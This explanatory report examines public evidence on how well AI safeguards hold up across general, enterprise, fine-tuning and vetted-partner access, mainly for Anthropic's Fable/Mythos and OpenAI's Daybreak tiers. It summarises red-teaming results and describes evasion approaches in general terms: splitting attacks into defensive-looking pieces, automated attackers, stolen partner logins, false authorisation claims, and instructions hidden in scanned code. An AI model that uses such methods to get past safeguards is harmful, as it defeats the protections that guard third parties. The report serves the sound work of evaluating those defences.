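# Public evidence on safeguards for enterprise, fine-tuning and partner access to AI models

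## What are privileged tiers, and what would show that their safeguards work?

An access tier is a set of conditions under which an AI developer lets a class of customers use a model. The conditions determine who may sign up, which requests the developer blocks, how long it keeps prompts and outputs, and whether customers may modify the model. A developer can offer several tiers for the same model.

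General access is what anyone can get by signing up for a chat product or an ordinary API account (an API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model). A student who registers with an email address to get help with chemistry homework has general access.

Privileged tiers are arrangements that give customers something they would not get through general access. This section covers three. Under enterprise access with special data terms, the customer gets more privacy. A law firm, for instance, may sign a contract that bars the developer from keeping prompts or answers after processing a request (zero data retention). Under fine-tuning access, the customer gets a customised model. An insurer uploads several thousand old claims letters, the developer trains a variant of its model on them, and the insurer uses that variant without receiving the weights, the numbers that make up the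 trained model. Under partner access, the developer blocks fewer of the customer's requests. A security company proves who it is, explains its work, and can then ask for an analysis of malicious code that the developer might refuse to give a student with general access. Developers often call such programmes "trusted access", but "vetted access" is more neutral.

One release can affect several tiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general release, reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners and introduced new privacy safeguards for business users. A customer can also be in more than one tier. For example, an OpenAI customer can have both zero data retention and vetted access for cybersecurity, which OpenAI grants separately.

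### The layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure against misuse. In February 2025 the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published recommendations called *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sort safeguards by their job. Access safeguards keep dangerous users out, system safeguards stop users who are already in from getting harmful behaviour, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working as attackers learn. A request passes through them in roughly the following order.

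Customer checks take place before a customer can send any requests. For general access, they may require only an email address and a payment card. Vetted access requires far more. For example, individuals who apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, must verify their identity and register a physical security key. The programme has a lower level, Daybreak Blue, and a higher level, Daybreak Red, which OpenAI reserves for organisations that pass a separate approval with stronger verification.

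Developers train models to decline certain requests. These trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they are copied whenever the weights are. Further training can remove them, as the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* points out for models whose weights are public.

Classifiers are separate models or probes that flag or block harmful requests and answers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a typical pair. An input classifier rejects and logs harmful requests before the main model has seen them, and an output classifier then reads the request and the answer together. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting.)

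Monitoring means reviewing traffic, during or after use, to find misuse that checks on individual requests miss. Someone who splits a harmful project into a hundred innocent-looking questions may pass every classifier but still stand out in a month of logs, if the provider keeps them.

The last step is enforcement. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Bans depend on customer checks, because without them a banned user could quickly open a new account.

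The privileged tiers change different layers. The table gives the typical pattern, from which individual contracts and programmes may depart.

| Tier | Customer checks | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access | Light | On | On | On | Warnings, suspensions, bans |
| Enterprise access with special data terms | A contract with a known company | As in general access | Mostly as in general access | Little or no stored traffic to review | Less evidence to act on |
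| Fine-tuning access | Vary | Open to change by the customer's training | On, but facing a changed model | Mostly as in general access | As in general access |
| Vetted access | Strict | On, or partly trained away | Relaxed for approved work | On, sometimes closer | Loss of approval as an added sanction |

A good result for one privileged tier is weak evidence for another. A strong classifier does not show that a developer can detect slow misuse by a customer whose prompts it deletes, or that a model will still refuse harmful requests after an insurer, or someone posing as one, has trained it further. The AI Security Institute counts vetted access itself as a safeguard because it keeps less guarded systems away from everyone else. It also lists fine-tuning services among the further forms of access that developers must defend.

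Relaxed safeguards are also rarely removed entirely. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, vetted defenders get fewer classifier refusals when they look for vulnerabilities or reverse-engineer malware, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft and similar activity. Safeguards also vary somewhat within general access. According to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, the company offers API customers extra safety filters on request and advises them to build their own checks.

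### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers often run it with safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure. A coverage test measures how often safeguards flag known harmful material when nobody is trying to evade them. In a robustness test, skilled people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. The most worrying result is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a field.

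Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a clear example of a coverage result. The cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to build working attacks on a browser component. But the benchmark's tasks were undisguised, unlike a real attacker's requests.

Testing a safeguard with undisguised requests can show that it fails against attackers, who could send the same requests, but not that it works against them. A safeguard that catches every undisguised request may still fail against the first competent attempt to get around it. If a capability evaluation shows that a model cannot help with a given harm even with its safeguards off, the developer doesn't need to show that safeguards against that harm work for any tier that uses the model unaltered. This is called an "inability" argument. If the model can help, the evaluation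 shows why safeguards matter but not whether they work.

Anthropic's card uses "red teaming" for two different kinds of test. One is a capability evaluation, in which experts probed a version without trained refusals to see how much it knew about biological and chemical weapons. The other is a robustness test, in which testers tried to break the cyber safeguards. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a statement that experts red-teamed a model unless they know which safeguards were active.

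### One model in three configurations

Ordinary customers get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with trained refusals and with system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards, but the model still refuses some requests. A developer could also remove both layers in the laboratory to measure raw capability. Clymer and colleagues call such a version, trained to answer every request, the pre-mitigation assistant.

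Suppose attackers get a harmful answer from the fully guarded version in 1% of attempts, and the version with all safeguards off always answers. We could not work out from these invented figures how often attacks would succeed against the partner version, which has refusals but no classifiers.

Those two numbers don't show how often an attacker would succeed without the classifiers. Let *a* be the share of attempts that get past the refusals and *b* the share that get past the classifiers. If the two layers fail independently, then *a* × *b* = 0.01. That fits *a* = 1% and *b* = 100%, in which case the classifiers blocked nothing. It also fits 10% and 10%, or *a* = 100% and *b* = 1%. Without the classifiers, the attacker succeeds at rate *a*, so the two measurements only place that rate between 1% and 100%. Independence is itself a simplification, since one trick may beat both layers, or a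 disguise that fools the classifiers may garble the request so badly that the model's answer is useless.

Clymer and colleagues express a similar point in units of time. Their model of misuse rests on the equation

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests an attacker needs answered, *Q* is how many he would make per day with an unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time he spends evading safeguards to get *r* answers. The functions *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>post</sub> give his chance of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. If he needs 100 answers at five a day, he reaches a certain chance of success on day 20 with the unguarded model. If evasion takes another 40 days, he reaches the same chance on day 60. Capability evaluations inform *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *Q*, while robustness tests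 supply *E*. *E* is zero with all safeguards off and equals the red team's measurement with all of them on. The partner version has its own *E*, which also has to be measured.

The same safety case makes this a formal condition by requiring the tested safeguards to be a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, so that any difference between the two makes the test result look worse than reality. A robustness test of the general version fails this condition if the developer cites it for a partner version with fewer layers. Testing the partner version's remaining layers would be much safer, because the result would also be informative about the general version, which has those layers and more.

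Customer checks further complicate the comparison, because an outsider must become a partner or steal a partner's login before he can take advantage of the missing classifiers. Strict checks may more than make up for the classifiers' absence, but neither a test of the general version nor a capability evaluation includes those checks.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack techniques. It reported 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% for the same model under Daybreak Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red. OpenAI presents the highest rate as a benefit to customers. The small increase from 1.5% to 2.0% suggests that trained refusals do most of the blocking for such requests, but it doesn't show how long those refusals would last against someone trying to get around them. GPT-5.6-Cyber had further training, so its 95.0% is not the result for GPT-5.6 Sol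 with its safeguards off.

### Six questions for any piece of evidence

The AI Security Institute's principles set out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they suffice, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient justification. Outside readers can turn the same steps into questions about any published result.

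1. Which configuration did the testers face? The answer should give the model version, the layers that were on, and the tier that uses this combination. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, warned the US government's AI Safety Institute that a developer's assessments and guardrails may not carry over to downstream applications, and asked for red teams to work in realistic deployment environments.
2. Against what attacker? Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. For vetted access, a dishonest employee of a partner or a thief with a partner's login seems a more natural assumption, and for zero data retention a patient user whose history nobody can review.
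3. Who did the testing? It might be staff, paid contractors, members of the public chasing a bounty, or a government institute. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Clymer and colleagues add that red teamers should earn large sums for success and hold no equity in the company.
4. With how much effort? An afternoon of failed attempts and three months of failed attempts can both appear in print as "no jailbreak found". A better record plots, for each tester, the hours spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled.
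5. With what result? "Broken" covers a great deal. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the unguarded model would have been.
6. Did anyone retest the fixes? Developers patch the holes that testers find, and a patch may stop one wording of an attack while its neighbours still work. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking safeguards over time.

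The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and suggests testing parts separately and then combining the results. For example, red teamers who kept losing their accounts to bans would spend less time looking for weaknesses, so Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost them, and adding a time penalty. A second team tries to get round the identity checks, and its results determine the size of the penalty. Those results apply only to the checks that team tested, so a tier with different checks needs a separate test.

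### Where the evidence appears

Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with their models on tests, risks and safeguards. The best cards state which configuration produced each number. A system card is good evidence of what the developer measured but weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the developer chose which tests to run and what to publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. Such reviews help readers judge how far to trust a system card, but they do not test the models.

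Anthropic describes its risk reports as accounts of how capabilities, threats and mitigations fit together across all its current models, whereas a system card covers one new model and what it changes. A risk report is therefore the natural place for an argument about tiers, such as why it is acceptable for vetted partners to use a model without a classifier. Such an argument is only as strong as the tests that support it.

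Evaluators' own reports are the strongest evidence on robustness if the evaluator had enough time and access to the configuration in question, but they are selective. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained early on that the British institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish only parts of its results, and not use its evaluations to certify systems as safe or unsafe. When a developer summarises an evaluator's findings in a system card, the developer may have chosen which findings to report, even though the testing was independent.

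Transparency reports mostly describe process. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which follows a standard questionnaire, OpenAI states, for example, that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on its GPT-4o model. This gives some indication of who did the testing and how much effort it involved, but not of what they managed to break. OpenAI also makes a useful acknowledgement about fine-tuning access in the report, which is that fine-tuning can change a system's behaviour, so risk scores may need ongoing validation.

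Help pages are good evidence of which configuration a customer can get, but almost no evidence of how well its safeguards work. Developers also revise these pages. In one version of its Daybreak page, OpenAI kept standard safeguards on its flagship model Astra for all Daybreak Blue customers, but in a later version it allowed reduced refusals for Blue users whose organisation also holds Red approval. Contracts are firmer evidence because they bind both sides, but outsiders seldom see them, and a promise to monitor or to delete data doesn't show that anyone has carried it out.

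### "Not tested" and "not disclosed"

A gap in these documents can mean several things. Sometimes the developer states that it did not run a test, so the gap can be classed as "not tested". For example, Anthropic states in a footnote to its system card that it did not directly compare the final Mythos 5 with the version without trained refusals, which it used for much of its weapons testing, though it expected the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

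Sometimes someone confirms that a test took place but withholds the details. There may be a good reason, such as not showing others how to carry out a working jailbreak, or withholding them may just be convenient. These cases are "not disclosed". Most often, nothing has been said publicly, which could mean either that no test took place or that one did and wasn't disclosed. These cases are best described as "no public evidence", a label that covers only the public record, not what happened inside the company.

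One product can fall under more than one of these headings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, it said that it had evaluated the model's cyber capabilities and placed them at its "High" level, below "Critical", and that a system card with further evaluations would follow. OpenAI had therefore tested the model's capabilities but disclosed only part of the results. It gave no result in the announcement on whether a determined attacker could defeat the safeguards that remain under Daybreak Red, and did not say whether anyone had tried.

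## How were the general and partner versions of one Anthropic model tested?

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models allow an unusually direct comparison between general and partner access because each Fable model has the same weights as its Mythos counterpart. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anyone can sign up for Fable, but Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted partners and relaxes some safeguards for them. Any difference in how much the two versions would help an attacker must therefore come from the safeguards or from the checks on who gets access.

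The split dates from April 2026, when Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These partners, who defend critical software under Project Glasswing, could upgrade to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic now also takes applications from security teams through its Cyber Verification Program and from biology researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the cyber programme covers both Mythos 5.1 and the newer Mythos 5.2, so the results below are for models that already have a successor.

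### A probe, a classifier and a weaker model

Fable's cyber safeguard works in two stages. First, a probe checks all of Fable's traffic for signs of suspicious cyber activity, using the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a classifier, itself a language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

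To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its own automated red-teamers. The training data emphasized long tasks that the model carries out in many steps by itself, because Anthropic thinks these tasks are what make large-scale abuse possible.

When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's apps, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told about the switch. Through the API, Fable refuses by default, but customers can turn on this fallback. Fable 5.1 also falls back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces.

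After the June launch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It includes prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission. Anthropic says it blocks the second group because legitimate and criminal requests differ mainly in who is asking and with what authority, which a classifier can't detect. Vetted access is an attempt to provide that information. Anthropic plans to keep blocking these requests on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

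### Which version faced which test

The table shows the main cyber tests in Anthropic's June system card and in its September card.

| Test | Kind | Version tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2026** | | | | |
| Anthropic's Firefox benchmark | Capability | Mythos 5, safeguards off | 250 attempts | Working exploit in 88.4% |
| AI Security Institute, simulated company network | Capability | Early versions of Mythos 5 | 10 attempts | Completed the attack in 6 |
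| ExploitBench | Coverage | Fable 5 | 410 runs | Safeguards flagged 407 |
| AI Security Institute, red teaming | Robustness | Fable 5, launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions; partial success on longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Robustness | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for specific tasks |
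| Private bug bounty | Robustness | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; hours not disclosed | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Robustness | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE | Robustness | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | From about 20 hours to about ten days, where disclosed | No universal jailbreak; some for specific tasks |
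| **September 2026** | | | | |
| Anthropic's Firefox benchmark | Capability | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | 250 attempts | Working exploit in 98.0% |
| Labelled harmful examples | Coverage | Fable 5.1 | Number not given in the text | At or near full marks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Robustness | Fable 5.1 | Eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | Robustness | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no full exploit from Fable alone |
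| 10a Labs | Robustness | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Robustness | Fable 5.1 | 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No exploit; useful answers to two questions |

All the robustness tests in the table targeted Fable or an Opus model with similar safeguards, not Mythos. Anthropic ran the capability evaluations on Mythos and published no separate cyber scores for Fable, explaining that the safeguards make Fable perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

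In the Firefox benchmark, the model gets a collection of known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into an exploit that can steal a secret. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% in the June tests. If the safeguards always leave an attacker with Opus 4.8, they remove most of the capability that makes Mythos 5.1 dangerous.

The coverage result from ExploitBench supports the argument only for attackers who don't try to hide. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns, or steps of the model's work, to flag a run, and each run could last up to 300 turns. The model could in principle do something useful in 27 turns, although Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on its cyber evaluations.

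### Attempts to break Fable's safeguards

For most of its red teaming, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would suggest effective blocking rather than a lack of skill. The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, building ransomware and breaking into a target system.

The AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It described its results as interim and warned against using the time it took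 to measure the safeguards' robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during the test.

An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name found the same safeguards much more effective. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single questions the partner asked, even when they were combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The two findings are compatible because the experts who succeeded, at least for short answers, had a few hours to build a new jailbreak.

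Anthropic's automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. It had up to 400 turns to get the target model to do a short hacking task, and could go back and try a different route whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence of an improvement between models, since the method was the same each time. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

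The contractors' results were mixed. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards like Fable's, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. The company had developed its method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It then spent about five more days on a known technique for finding universal jailbreaks but found none. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed. ALICE noticed inconsistent blocking in borderline cases but could not complete any of the tasks.

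### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

Anthropic's launch post says an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, those hours come from the public contest, in which people attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus. The private contest on Fable 5 brought 2,000 submissions, and Anthropic gives no hours for it.

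The 1,000 hours figure is also an estimate. Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts and believed they represented "on the order of" 1,000 hours of effort. That averages about 36 seconds per attempt, so many may have been quick tries.

If we accept the estimate, we can calculate how much the blank result rules out. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

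*e*<sup>−1,000λ</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 1,000 ≈ 0.003

The upper bound is therefore about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, ten people working 40-hour weeks, or 400 hours in total, would have about a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in their first week (1 − *e*<sup>−1.2</sup>). The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the bounty results are not enough to establish that. Anthropic itself expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts.

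The same method gives an upper bound on the rate of jailbreaks that work on a specific task. The public contest produced two such jailbreaks, so the best estimate is two per 1,000 hours and the upper bound is about six.

These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The bounds double if the contestants spent only 500 hours. The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful because attackers learn. The AI Security Institute extended its approach from single answers to multi-step tasks in a couple of days, and Trajectory Labs reused work from an earlier version. Members of the public may also achieve much less in 1,000 hours than specialists would. Finally, the contestants had no API access and could not rewind a conversation after a block, which made their job harder than a real attacker's.

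The bound's main limitation is that it applies only to the configuration that people attacked. It carries over to Fable 5 if the fitted probe makes little difference, which is plausible, but the contest did not test this. Trajectory Labs ran the only robustness test of Fable 5.1 with a published number of hours. It found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours, which gives an upper bound of about 40 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The calculation does not apply to a cyber partner using Mythos without these classifiers, because the partner has nothing to jailbreak at that layer.

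### Fable after launch

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a weakness almost immediately. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

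The severity of the jailbreak is debatable. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only got through requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Fable's classifiers block as a precaution. Comparing other models is a sensible way to measure the damage, but Anthropic judged the severity itself, while two of its products were suspended.

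Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable, the general version, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found them "extraordinarily strong", but does not give the hours spent testing or the success rates. For Mythos, the partner version, the government approved access for a set of American organisations, a smaller group than before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that Mythos was still limited to such a group when Fable returned.

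Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit new jailbreaks of Fable, and drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. It scores a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. In June, Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak. In the September card, it made the weaker claim that it had no evidence of a *critical* one for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. A universal jailbreak known only to an expert who keeps it private would get no points for how easily others could obtain it, and might not count as critical.

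Meanwhile, the safeguards kept changing. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, where the search more often precedes an attack. It is still not allowed to develop exploits. Much of what the Amazon researchers extracted in June is therefore now permitted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives. Each change makes older robustness results a little less informative, so Anthropic was right to commission new tests for Fable 5.1.

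Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one was finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers split an attack into pieces that looked defensive or educational and did not tell Fable 5.1 what they were for. Four of these ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had assembled the pieces or supplied the part aimed at the target. Anthropic does not count these as serious failures because it expects that weaker models could do much the same by themselves. Monitoring is meant to catch attacks like these.

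Anthropic reports no bug bounty and no test by the AI Security Institute in the robustness section of the September card. The published evidence for Fable 5.1 therefore involves fewer outside attackers than the June evidence, but it matches the released model more closely than much of the June evidence does.

### What protects the partner version?

Anthropic describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 in three ways in the same system card. According to the summary, the model has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable; according to the introduction, it "relaxes certain" safeguards in particular fields; and according to the methods section, it "has no safeguards".

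The most likely explanation is that Anthropic uses the name Mythos 5.1 for both a test configuration, with every safeguard off that Anthropic can switch off, and a product for partners, who may get a more limited exemption. The distinction is less clear in the cyber chapter, where Anthropic writes that its safeguards-off results reflect what partners with cyber access can use. The cyber classifiers are apparently off for those partners.

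"No safeguards" cannot include trained refusals, because Mythos still refuses. Without classifiers or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.1% of harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, which covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. For the 5.1 model, the figure was 94.7%, rising to 99.5% with the instructions that Anthropic adds in its chat product. Mythos 5 was not available in that product, so its partners did not have those instructions unless they wrote similar ones themselves. Most of the decline since Anthropic's previous model, Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs, not from hacking.

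These are the most useful public figures on the protections that partners keep, but they mainly describe coverage because the requests are plain single questions. Anthropic also tested longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushes towards something harmful, and the 5.1 model did about as well as Mythos 5 overall. A simulated user following a script is a much weaker test than a skilled attacker with days to spare. Anthropic's separate audit of the model's behaviour found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This is especially relevant to partner access because a thief with a partner's login would have good reason to make such claims.

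Partners also differ in which safeguards they lose. In the launch post, Anthropic said that Glasswing members would get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Its planned biology programme would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. If Anthropic followed that plan, the cyber robustness tests on Fable apply quite well to biology partners, who face the same cyber classifiers as general users. The tests provide almost no evidence about security partners, who would use the model without those safeguards.

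Anthropic has long used narrow classifiers against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. For Fable 5, it added much broader ones to keep well-resourced groups from using the model for dangerous frontier research. These initially sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mostly to help people with everyday health and study questions. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

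Capability evaluations explain why Anthropic restricts this tier too. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease with the help of Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is whether a model can replace scarce world-class experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models and warned that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore can't defend biology partner access by arguing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

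The remaining safeguards are customer checks, monitoring and enforcement. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring among its safeguards, and in June it required 30-day retention for all Fable and Mythos traffic, which gives it records to monitor. The cyber chapters of the two cards contain no results on whether an impostor could pass the vetting or how quickly Anthropic would notice a stolen login. Anthropic may have tested both without saying so.

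### Claude Security

Direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting, but all Claude Enterprise customers can use its capabilities through Claude Security. This product scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. It ran on Mythos 5.1 when that model came out, and Anthropic has since moved it to Mythos 5.2.

Claude Security differs from partner access in that the customer gets the results of a fixed task and, going by the product description, can't simply ask for ransomware. The product's design takes the place of the vetting used elsewhere. Anthropic also already lets any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so the extra risk may be small.

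Testing could show how easily a dishonest customer could misuse Claude Security. The customer might upload someone else's code and use the list of flaws to plan an attack, hide instructions in the code to make the underlying model do something other than scan it, or use a suggested patch to work out an exploit. The cyber chapter of the September card contains no coverage or robustness results for Claude Security. The results for Fable 5.1 don't show how Claude Security would perform, because Claude Security has a different interface and runs on the version with fewer safeguards.

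### Does a test without safeguards already show the worst case?

Anthropic could reasonably reply that it has tested the partner version in the harshest possible way, because it measured what Mythos can do with its safeguards off. Any protections that still apply to partners can only reduce those capabilities. On this view, a robustness test would add little, since it would show nothing new about the model even if the remaining safeguards failed completely.

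The reply is partly persuasive. A capability evaluation does show Anthropic how much harm the wrong partner could do, and there would be little point in jailbreak tests of a classifier that the partner doesn't have. But Mythos 5.1 writes a working exploit in 98% of attempts on a demanding benchmark, so Anthropic can't argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm. The case for partner access has to be that misuse is rare and short-lived, and a capability evaluation doesn't measure how often misuse happens or how long it lasts.

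Suppose a thief with a partner's login can produce one exploit every two hours. The thief would have 12 exploits if Anthropic noticed after a day and about 360 if it noticed after a month, even though the model's benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

The measured worst case may also understate or overstate the real one. The AI Security Institute, which tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks, noted that a larger computing budget would probably have improved the results. It added that nobody was defending those networks, so the tests may have been easier than real attacks in that respect.

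To test the safeguards that cyber partner access depends on, someone would apply to the Cyber Verification Program under a false identity, or use a partner's account in ways the partner never would, and record how far they got before Anthropic stopped them. Such a test would be quite different from the bug bounty.

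## What do OpenAI, Google and other developers disclose about models for vetted users?

Anthropic gives vetted partners the same model as the public, with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also relaxes the safeguards on its ordinary models for vetted customers, but it trains separate models for security work as well, and it has reorganised the programme several times since February 2026. The separate models make the evidence harder to interpret, because a model trained further for security work may be more skilled than the general one and refuse less. Test results for the general model therefore don't carry over to the security model, even if both have the same safeguards.

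### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives much the same reason as Anthropic for checking who its users are: defenders and attackers can send the same requests. The programme began as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). From then on, security professionals could run into these safeguards in ordinary chat too.

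| 2026 | Model and level | Who qualifies | What OpenAI relaxes | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex, Trusted Access | Users who pass identity and trust checks; by invitation for more permissive models | Limits on potentially high-risk security work | Data theft, malware, destructive or unauthorised testing |
| May | GPT-5.5, Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Classifier refusals | Credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third-party systems |
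| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Trained refusals too | Unauthorised use; no separate list |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | System-level screening of cyber requests | Whatever the model itself refuses, such as attack tests on systems in live use |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations at launch; later, applications from organisations only | Trained refusals too | No list in the launch post |
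| September | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations at first | Nothing at first; later, refusals for customers in organisations with Red approval | Full cyber safeguards for everyone else |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | Selected Red customers | Refusals of exploit development and similar research | Some requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure |

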